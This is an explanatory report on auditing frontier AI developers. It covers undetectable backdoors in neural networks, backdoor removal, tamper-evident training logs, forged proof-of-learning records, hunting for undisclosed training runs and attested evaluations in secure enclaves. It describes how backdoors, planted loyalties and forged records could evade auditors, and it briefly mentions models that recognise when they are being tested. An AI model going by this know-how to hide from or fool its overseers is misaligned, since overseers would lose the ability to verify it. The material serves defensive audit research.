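In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger kind of undetectability for some deep networks. Even an auditor with the full weights and unlimited computing power could do little better than guess. The network has to meet three constraints:

- Its first layer multiplies the $n$ input numbers by a table of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. This turns them into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training never changes the table.
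- The remaining layers are "bi-Lipschitz", which means that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. Let $\beta$ be the ratio between the most and the least they can stretch a distance.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

Any efficient training algorithm that produces such networks has a backdoored version that also gives the developer a secret list of numbers $z$. Adding $z$ to any input $x$ gives a different input with almost the same output. The developer could use this, for instance, to alter an image so that a matching system still treats it as the original.

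Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The theorem shows that this distance between honest and backdoored models is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the distance is $d$ and an auditor receives one model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, the best possible test gives the right answer with probability $(1+d)/2$.

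The second part of the theorem concerns the developer's advantage. An outsider can also look for pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs. The backdoor's strength is the smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest that the developer gets by adding $z$. Again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is at least

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}}.$$

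If a network's first layer compresses a million inputs to 10,000 numbers, the distance is about $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so even the best possible test would be right only 55% of the time. The strength is about $2^{100}/10^5$, or $10^{25}$, divided by $\beta$. If the first layer outputs 100,000 numbers instead, the best possible test could be right up to 66% of the time, and the formula gives a strength below 1, which is no advantage. The result depends on heavy compression.

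A simple test comes close to the bound on detection. The auditor squares every number in the first layer and adds up the squares. In the example with 10,000 numbers, planting the backdoor lowers the expected total by about 10,000, but the total for honest models has a standard deviation of about 141,000, so testing one model provides almost no evidence. To see a difference of two standard deviations, the auditor would need around 800 independently trained models, all backdoored in this way.

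Bogdanov and colleagues also built a demonstration that compares pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. That is too little compression for the formulas to guarantee much. Ignoring constants, they give a distance of 0.57 and a strength below 1. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, adding the planted $z$ moved the output over 100 million times less than adding the best alternative found by three search algorithms. This backdoor is far stronger than the theorem predicts, but backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues think they may still be computationally undetectable, but nobody has proved this.

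The theorem proves that the backdoor is undetectable without relying on any unproven assumption, so a better algorithm for lattice problems would not make it easier to detect. But the developer's advantage depends on the unproven assumption that no efficient algorithm solves the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. If such an algorithm exists, outsiders might also be able to find pairs with nearly identical outputs. A faster algorithm for lattices with special algebraic structure would not necessarily help them do so, because the assumption concerns lattices in general.

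Finding such a pair wouldn't prove that the developer had planted anything. Honestly trained networks of this kind almost certainly contain similar pairs, although normally nobody can find them.

### What the theorems leave open

| Result | What the auditor has | Models covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, first result | Answers only | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
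| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022, second result | Weights, training data and random numbers | Two simple kinds of network | A lattice problem or sparse principal component analysis is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Networks obfuscated after training | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the developer's advantage |

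None of the white-box theorems covers a frontier language model trained in the ordinary way. Training changes such a model's first layer, but the theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues requires that layer to stay random. Its second constraint, that later layers must not compress, would probably exclude even a standard classifier with ten possible answers. The result closest to current practice may be that of Choudhary and colleagues (2026). Khilar describes it as extending computational undetectability to pretrained image models, including vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models.

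The theorems also concern narrow kinds of control. The developer can change a classifier's answer by slightly altering the input, or find two inputs with nearly the same output. Neither ability is the same as hiding a general goal, such as favouring the developer whenever a conversation turns to regulation. Some of the theorems also give the developer less power than they might seem to. Bogdanov and colleagues note that in the 2022 result for random Fourier features, an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

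A backdoor in a frontier model may still be hard to find. Existing scanners can miss one planted by someone who knows how they work, and nobody has proved that a reliable scanner for large language models is possible.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a more encouraging result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. If a model learns to recognise the triggers through training, an investigator with as many labelled examples as the planter used can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises them about as well. If the triggers are too hard to learn from examples, the planter can't install the backdoor this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The backdoor worked and the investigator could reconstruct its secret rule when the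 rule was learnable, but both the backdoor and the reconstruction failed when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

This result helps most after an incident, when investigators have examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. An auditor starting from nothing has no such examples, and Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. The theorem also doesn't cover a developer that edits the weights or chooses the random numbers. It therefore constrains an outsider or junior employee who can only add training examples much more than it constrains the company.

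### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone might remove a backdoor that no test can detect, comparing it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $N$, keeping only the remainder after division by $N$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants $x + y$ can pick a random number $u$ and have the program calculate $(x + u) + (y - u)$ instead. The result should be the same, but the three steps use random-looking inputs, so a fault on the original inputs is unlikely to matter. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this 101 times with different values of $u$ and takes the most common answer, it will be right about 99%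 of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can remove backdoors from some machine learning models. The methods need only black-box access and assume nothing about the model that the user can't check, but they require the correct answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function that depends mostly on a few simple patterns. Some of the methods produce an entire clean model, while others correct one answer at a time, which can be much more efficient.

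Nobody knows a comparable formula for the right answer to a request for medical advice or computer code, so these methods can't yet clean a chat model. Simpler approaches have weaker guarantees. Adding random noise to an input can disrupt a backdoor, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warned in 2022 that this works only if the defender knows how large the planter's changes to the input can be. They also showed that signature-based backdoors can survive further training.

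Experiments on removing backdoors from language models have given mixed results. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more specialised method that removed backdoors more effectively without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders still can't be certain that a treated model is clean. In an audit, cleaning a copy helps customers only if the developer deploys it, so the auditor would have to test the cleaned version and confirm that it had replaced the original.

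In 2024, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues asked a more general question about when a defence is possible. They described a game in which an attacker alters a function at one randomly chosen input, the trigger, while changing its behaviour on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives the altered function and an input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. Khilar gives the best achievable confidence as

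$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of functions the attacker may use, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures the set's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. A more flexible set makes an altered answer easier to hide, while a smaller $\varepsilon$ makes it harder.

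If the VC dimension is a billion, and the constant is ignored, the formula guarantees a good defence only when the attacker changes far fewer than one input in a billion. Large neural networks are very flexible, so the bound is of little use for frontier models. It also doesn't account for computing time, and a defence that is possible in principle may take too long to run. Decision trees, which classify an input by a series of simple questions, can be defended efficiently. A defender can inspect the tree without running it on any other inputs.

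The game also shows why it matters who chooses the trigger. Christiano and colleagues assume the trigger is random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but assume the attacker can't control the correct answers. A developer training a frontier model can influence both.

### Randomness the developer cannot choose

A developer can plant several of the undetectable backdoors just by controlling the random numbers used in training. In the theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues, honest and backdoored training differ only in how the developer generates the random first layer. An auditor who can't detect such a backdoor may still be able to prevent it by keeping the developer from choosing those numbers.

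Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) suggest three ways to do this. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that it generated them properly, or several parties can generate them together. For the third option, each party picks a random number and publishes a commitment to it. Once everyone has committed, they reveal their numbers, and software combines them into a seed from which it derives all the randomness used in training. If at least one party chose at random and kept its number secret until everyone had committed, the others could not have steered the outcome. The rules should also say what happens if someone refuses to reveal a number, because the last party to reveal could otherwise block a seed it disliked.

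Restarting training with new seeds would not help the developer much. A random first layer probably still maps some pairs of inputs to nearly identical outputs, but under the same lattice assumption that protected the planter's advantage, the developer has no efficient way to find those pairs.

The parties have to agree on the seed before training starts, so this can't help with a model that already exists. The auditor also needs evidence that the developer used the seed and didn't edit the weights afterwards. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that proving this would take considerably more computation than training. They also point out that such proofs suit a customer who specifies the training algorithm and only rents computing power. A frontier developer chooses the data, the architecture and the algorithm, and could use any of them to plant a backdoor even if others chose the seed.

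## Checking training records and logs

Suppose a developer promises to train its next model on an agreed dataset, using a random seed that several parties generated together. To check the promise afterwards, an auditor needs a record of the training run, but outsiders rarely see much of one. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires its training data.

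A complete and accurate training log would show which data the developer used, in what order, and how the weights changed. That could expose a loyalty planted in the model. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, checking the training data revealed a loyalty that questioning the model had not.

Deployment logs record which version of a model was running, with which hidden instructions and filters, and who approved it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to work out which version the customer used, but the information is scattered across configuration files, tracking software and email threads. The paper proposes recording approvals and exemptions in the same log as technical changes, so that an investigator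 can see whether a change went live before anyone had approved it.

An auditor can't assume that a developer's training log is accurate and complete, because the developer might name a dataset it didn't use or leave out an entire training run.

### Detecting later edits

If a log simply sits on the developer's server, someone can remove, edit or regenerate entries after training without leaving any evidence, as *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) points out. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. Each entry gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

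$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_t)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two pieces. Changing entry 40 changes its hash and every later hash.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that begins with a Merkle root of the identifiers of all the training documents. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the software adds the step number, the documents in that batch, the model's test results and a commitment to its new weights. An auditor should insist that the identifiers are hashes of the text, because if they were only names, the developer could rewrite a document without changing the root.

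A hash chain alone doesn't stop a developer from editing an entry and recomputing all the later hashes, or from deleting the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain. An outsider therefore has to hold a recent hash. For example, if the developer sends one to a timestamping service every hour, it can secretly rewrite only what it has logged since the last timestamp. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* describes publishing a Merkle root of the log on a blockchain, which keeps the entries private but lets an auditor check any one of them later.

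A developer could still keep several logs, timestamp them all, and show the auditor the most flattering one. The developer and the auditor should agree before training starts on which log the audit will use.

A timestamped chain, like any other commitment, can't show that the entries were true or complete when the developer made them. Ojewale and colleagues say only that their check shows a timeline is complete "relative to the stored log". If a computing cluster never sent records to the log, its training runs would leave no visible gap.

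### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Training records are easier to check than most business records because an outsider can recompute parts of them. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. At each step, the software measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts a batch of examples, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Anyone who has the weights from before a step, the batch and the settings can repeat the step and compare the result with the record.

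Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, built a protocol on this idea. The trainer saves the weights at regular checkpoints, together with the settings, the order of the data and signatures of the data. A verifier starts from a checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps and gets new weights $W'_{t+k}$. The segment passes if

$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) < \delta,$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\delta$ is a tolerance for rounding differences between machines. To save work, the verifier can repeat only the largest updates, on the theory that a forged record needs bigger jumps than an honest one.

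Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) challenged this with a method that invented the checkpoints and then altered training examples to fit them. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues found that the method worked only if the forger could choose how far apart the checkpoints were. In one experiment, the settings allowed the weights to differ by 10% after 100 steps. The method failed when the interval and the tolerance were both ten times smaller.

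But Fang and colleagues, who included all seven of the protocol's inventors, then found forgeries that took less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. Some exploited a fixed tolerance that was too loose for small updates. Others exploited the rule for choosing which updates to check, so the verifier checked valid ones and missed the rest. A tolerance that shrinks with the size of the update stopped all the known attacks. Even so, they concluded that nobody can prove such a protocol secure without a better understanding of how training works.

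The auditor should set the checkpoint interval, and should choose some segments at random after the developer has committed to the record.

The protocol was originally meant to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work done by outside contractors. In those cases, a cheater wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer hiding what it trained on has already paid that cost and may be willing to spend even more on a convincing forgery.

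### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check what data a model was trained on. The developer gives the auditor the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. A hash of the data determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, which makes it much harder to construct a false training history that ends in the same model.

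Repeating the whole run would be too expensive, so the auditor uses cheaper tests to decide which segments to retrain. One test relies on a model's tendency to predict text unusually well just after training on it. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen examples} - \text{loss on } d.$$

If the record is accurate, $M$ should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on $d$. This happened in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. The auditor also looks for sudden changes in the loss and unusually large changes in the weights. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

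The auditor then retrains every suspicious segment and some randomly chosen ones. Starting from the recorded weights $W_{i-1}$, the auditor gets $\hat{W}_i$ and compares it with the recorded $W_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}.$$

An error of 0.1 means the two results differ by a tenth of the distance the weights moved during the segment. The auditor runs some honest segments several times to learn how much error to tolerate.

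| False record | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Joins the histories of two different runs | A large jump in the weights; the later model shows no memory of the earlier data |
| Includes invented checkpoints between two real ones | The model hasn't memorised the data it supposedly just trained on |
| Lists data that the developer didn't use | Too many of the listed examples look unfamiliar to the model; retraining gives different weights |
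| Omits data used throughout the run | Retraining a few random segments |
| Omits a large amount of data used in one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, followed by retraining |
| Omits a modest amount of data used in a few segments | Often nothing |
| Omits a small direct edit to the weights | Nothing in these tests |

To simulate undeclared data, Choi and colleagues added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data as computer code to one of GPT-2's 18 training segments. The memorisation test missed both additions, because an auditor can't test for documents they don't know about. But the weights changed noticeably more than in neighbouring segments, and retraining revealed the difference.

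The last two rows of the table are the most worrying for an auditor looking for backdoors. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect them. A backdoor may need very little data even in a very large model, since researchers found in 2025 that the number of poisoned examples required stays nearly constant as models grow.

The method also excludes reinforcement learning, where nobody can commit to the dataset in advance because the model produces much of it during training. It therefore couldn't verify the OpenAI training run that METR is examining in its pilot.

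### How many segments to retrain

Suppose the record has 1,000 segments and the auditor retrains 50 of them at random. If the developer falsified one segment, the auditor has a 5% chance of choosing it. If the developer falsified twenty, the chance of choosing at least one is about

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

To raise that to 95%, the auditor would have to retrain about 140 segments. If only one segment were false, the auditor would have to retrain 950. If the original run cost $100 million, retraining 50 segments would cost around $5 million, 140 around $14 million, and 950 nearly as much as the run. The cheaper tests can improve these odds by pointing to suspicious segments, but only if the falsification leaves a visible trace. The calculation also assumes that retraining always exposes a false segment, but a small change could fall within the tolerance.

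The auditor also needs suitable machines. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a chosen segment, saving checkpoints closer together. The auditor would then pick a smaller segment, and they would repeat the process until the segment was small enough for the auditor to check independently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes sending the whole record to a data centre that both sides trust, where the auditor could rerun parts of it.

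Storage is a smaller problem, since developers already save checkpoints during large runs. A thousand checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model would take two petabytes at two bytes per parameter. The auditor would also need the optimizer's state (the running averages that influence later updates), which could multiply that figure several times.

### Checking during training

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the auditor's work by having the developer check the run as it happens. Software running alongside the training program adds a signed entry to a hash chain after every update. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data, the weights and the optimizer's state. The software fingerprints the weights by multiplying them by a fixed random matrix. A change to the weights that leaves this fingerprint intact has to affect many of them at once, which makes it easier to detect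 in other ways.

The software also replays about 1% of the updates and checks that they follow from the declared data and code. The auditor then only has to check the finished record, which takes a single processor core and little memory.

For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of false data records whenever there was enough data for a successful poisoning attack. However, they spread the false entries evenly across the run. If a developer falsified only one update, the software would have about a 1% chance of replaying it.

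The system also depends on a program that runs on the developer's own computers and signs the entries. Its code is deliberately hard to read, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but it is less safe for a frontier developer with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace that assumption. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that they can certify each update on committed data and weights. However, they are still too slow for large runs.

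Frontier training runs are much larger than the test, which used a two-billion-parameter model on two chips. If the 19% overhead stayed the same, a 90-day run would take about 17 days longer, and many developers would resist that delay. The overhead was lowest when the chips spent much of their time exchanging data, which is also common in large runs, so it may not grow out of proportion to the size of the run.

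### Training data that passes a screen

Even with an accurate record, the auditor has to decide whether the data is harmful, and software has to do most of the screening. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested two automated screens on several kinds of training data. They flagged between 76% and 99% of examples containing openly bad medical or financial advice, but at most 2.25% of the examples in any set that taught a false fact. Some of those false-fact sets made the model misaligned, and the screens couldn't distinguish them from similar sets that didn't.

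In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that diluting poisoned data doesn't always weaken its effect and can strengthen it.

An auditor therefore needs to examine how the data changed the model. If the training record shows when each dataset entered the run, the auditor can test the checkpoints from before and after. For the neutrality claim, they could measure $\theta$ in both. If the model's partiality towards its developer rose suddenly, they would know which data to investigate, even if every document had passed the screen. These tests could still miss a loyalty that only appears in response to a trigger.

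### Finding runs that nobody logged

A developer could keep perfect records of every training run it discloses and leave out the run most relevant to the audit. To find an undisclosed run, the auditor has to look for the resources it would have used, especially chips, electricity and money.

A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 60 million, and maintenance and idle time for another 5 million, then 7 million are unexplained. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, that comes to about 4.2 million chip-hours, so the company could have trained the entire model in the unexplained time.

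Training the same model on another 10 million tokens would take only about four chip-hours, too few for any realistic accounting to detect, but it might be enough to change how the model behaves. Counting chip-hours can therefore help an auditor find undisclosed models, but not a small amount of extra training on a disclosed one.

The auditor also has to check the company's figures against outside sources. They can compare chip manufacturers' sales records with a count of the chips in the data centre, and use electricity meters to look for activity that the logs omit. If each chip draws 700 watts under load, 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. If a data centre used that much power during a week when the company reported it idle, the company would need a good explanation. But power use alone can't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

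When a developer rents chips, the auditor should get the cloud provider's own bills and usage records directly from the provider. This works less well if the provider has invested in the developer, and it can't reveal a contract with another provider that the auditor doesn't know about.

The chips could eventually supply better evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests having individual chips occasionally save a signed hash of the weights in their memory. The auditor could then check whether the declared training runs explain these snapshots. The estimate in mid-2025 was one to five years of development.

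For now, assessors often depend on what companies choose to provide. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, and approved which non-public details METR could publish. METR had much better access than a public product offers, but readers still have to trust that no company left out a more capable model.

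### Whether staff can speak freely

Employees may know about a run that appears in no log. An auditor can separately interview the people who train models, manage the chips and pay the bills, and ask which large projects they worked on. Hiding a major run would then require several people to give the same false account. A small retraining job might involve only one or two people, so interviews are less likely to reveal it. Interviews also work only if staff believe they can answer honestly without risking their jobs.

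OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 raised doubts about that. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information With Outside Group* (2026) covered the dismissals on October 2. A week later, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the decision was related to safety concerns or speaking out.

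Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

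Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a trusted assessor, and it may be unable to explain the details without revealing more. But if Korbak's account is accurate, he lost his job over how he did work the company had assigned him.

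The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on which account is true. The researchers wrote that they feared the communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company. They have an interest in the dispute, but a colleague might understandably now hesitate to answer an assessor's question. The colleague may hesitate even more if the assessor has to involve OpenAI first, as Apollo's team does when staff without prior approval contact it.

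Before an audit starts, the developer could state in writing which subjects staff may discuss, provide a secure way to share documents, and promise not to punish anyone for answering within those limits. Someone outside management could settle disputes about whether a disclosure was allowed. Staff would know which details to remove, and the company could still act against real leaks. Without such protection, an auditor should give little weight to the fact that no employee reported a hidden training run.

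## Running the tests inside attested hardware

Training records and interviews both depend on the developer's employees. An auditor who only needs to know what ran during a test can rely on a chip manufacturer instead, by running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a chip.

TEEs could also ease the dispute over access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes developers who restrict access over security fears and evaluators who then lack the information they need. Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them. A TEE can run the auditor's tests on the developer's weights without either side seeing the other's material, and the chip signs a statement of what ran.

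If the auditor has read and approved all the software in the TEE, the developer also can't edit the answers or send only the best of several. If the auditor trusts the hardware, a TEE can keep the questions hidden with far less computation than the encrypted queries that Godinot and colleagues considered.

### What the chip signs

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. When a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the TEE holds in memory. As the software loads, each layer records the hash of the next before handing over control. The chip then signs the list of hashes.

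The signed report includes a random number from the auditor, so the developer can't reuse an old report. It also includes a public key created inside the TEE. Only the software in that TEE can decrypt what the auditor encrypts with this key.

A hash is useful only if the auditor knows which program it belongs to. The software should therefore be reproducible, meaning that anyone who builds it from the public source code gets a file with the same hash. The lowest layers of software are secret, so the auditor has to trust Intel or AMD for those. These layers are the same for every customer, which at least keeps a developer from using a special version for one audit.

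Each side may also want to hide parts of its own code. Trask and colleagues propose a list of permitted operations, such as adding tables of numbers, that can't send data out of the TEE. Each side could then hide some of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only permitted operations. This keeps the auditor's questions from leaking, but it may not stop a developer from cheating, because a filter that recognises test questions needs only arithmetic. An auditor who distrusts the developer should therefore insist on reading the code that runs the model.

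### Attestable Audits, step by step

In June 2025, *Attestable Audits* set out a complete procedure, from preparing the model to serving it to users:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer first sends an encrypted copy to a TEE that quantizes it. The chip signs a statement linking the hash of the smaller version to the hash of the original.
2. The auditor agrees the test code and dataset with a regulator. The auditor and the developer then check the attestation of a fresh TEE, encrypt their material and load it.
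3. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the test code and the model from interfering with the rest of the software.
4. The tests produce a single overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the dataset, and the TEE publishes it in a public log.
5. To serve users, the developer loads the model into another TEE, which compares the model's hash with the log and stops if they differ. Each user sends an encrypted prompt and gets an answer with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

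The design has six security goals. The attestation must identify the model and tie the result to an approved version of the audit. The weights and tests must stay confidential, while the TEE's software, the hashes and the build steps must be public. The TEE must keep nothing between sessions, so that each user starts with empty memory. Users must be able to verify that an answer came from the audited model.

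That last goal matters most if a developer might swap models. A customer who gets an attestation with every answer can notice a switch that random replays might miss. This works only if the customer's software checks the signatures and the developer serves everyone from TEEs.

The preparation step creates a loophole by letting a developer have the quantized model audited and then serve the original. This assumes that the quantized model is a valid approximation of the original, which isn't always true for safety.

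The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors (CPUs). The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, the same model ran at 16 bits on a graphics chip (GPU).

| | CPU with TEE | Same number of CPU cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
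|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE roughly doubled the cost of using a CPU, mainly because it required a larger machine. It cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with a CPU without a TEE. At these speeds, writing 500 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 23 hours in the TEE and 12 minutes on the GPU.

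### A valid signature on a weak test

An attestation can establish that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of tests, but not that the tests were any good. The signature on the results of ten easy questions would be just as valid as the signature on the results of a thorough audit.

Even a reasonable test has limits that the hardware can't remove. If a model gave no toxic answers to 500 random prompts, its true rate of toxic answers could still be as high as about 0.6%. Running the test inside a TEE also doesn't make it easier to catch backdoors or models that recognize when they're being tested.

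Keeping the questions secret makes the quality of the tests harder to judge, because readers of the public log see only a hash of the questions. Having a regulator read the questions provides some reassurance. The auditor could also publish them after retiring them, so that anyone could check them against the hash and judge their quality.

Reporting only an overall result protects the developer's secrets but gives the auditor little to investigate. An auditor testing the neutrality claim would want to read the answers about each news story as well as get a value for $\theta$. If the developer agrees to release those answers, the TEE could encrypt them so that only the auditor can read them.

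### Pilots with Anthropic and Google

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, software that lets organisations approve and run computations on each other's private data. In 2024 it tried the software with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a very small test in which both sides used stand-ins for their secrets: the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Most of that time went on agreeing what to run, while transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds.

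The first test with real secrets on both sides came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it on August 27, 2026. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content in the local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

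The pilot was mainly meant to keep test questions out of future training data, and it is a real advance in doing that. It would be much less convincing as an audit of a developer that might cheat. Google built the model, owned the cloud it ran on, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Google also found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components, so nobody outside the company could inspect all the code, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system builds either, because those require private signing keys.

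The pilot also didn't include the final step of *Attestable Audits*, in which users check the model for themselves. An auditor would still need to compare the weights in the TEE with the ones behind the public product.

PySyft has other uses in audits. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders could investigate a training dataset they weren't allowed to see. This could help an auditor look for planted data. NIST, the US standards agency, has announced that its AI centre, CAISI, will work with OpenMined on confidential evaluations.

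### Frontier models need more than one chip

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, which means running programs in TEEs. The Gemini pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s for the weights alone.

The chips would also have to encrypt what they send one another. Even then, someone watching the timing of the messages might learn something about the model, a risk that the 2024 pilot left for future research. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of H100 and newer B200 chips as their next milestone. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that confidential evaluation needed to become significantly more efficient before it would be viable for frontier models.

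It isn't clear how much the TEE itself would slow a large audit. Both PySyft papers cite NVIDIA's 2023 figure of less than 5% without measuring it themselves. *Attestable Audits* gives an expected overhead of about five times for a production system on GPUs. The engineering around the chip may add more overhead than the encryption does.

### When the developer owns the machine

Manufacturers designed TEEs mainly to protect a cloud company's customers from its software and staff. The manufacturers assume that the operator might control every program on the machine, but not that it would tamper with the hardware. In an audit, the operator may be the developer under examination, with the machine in its own building and a strong reason to tamper with it. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out that an attestation certifies which code is running but not where, so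 the auditor can't tell whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or a private laboratory.

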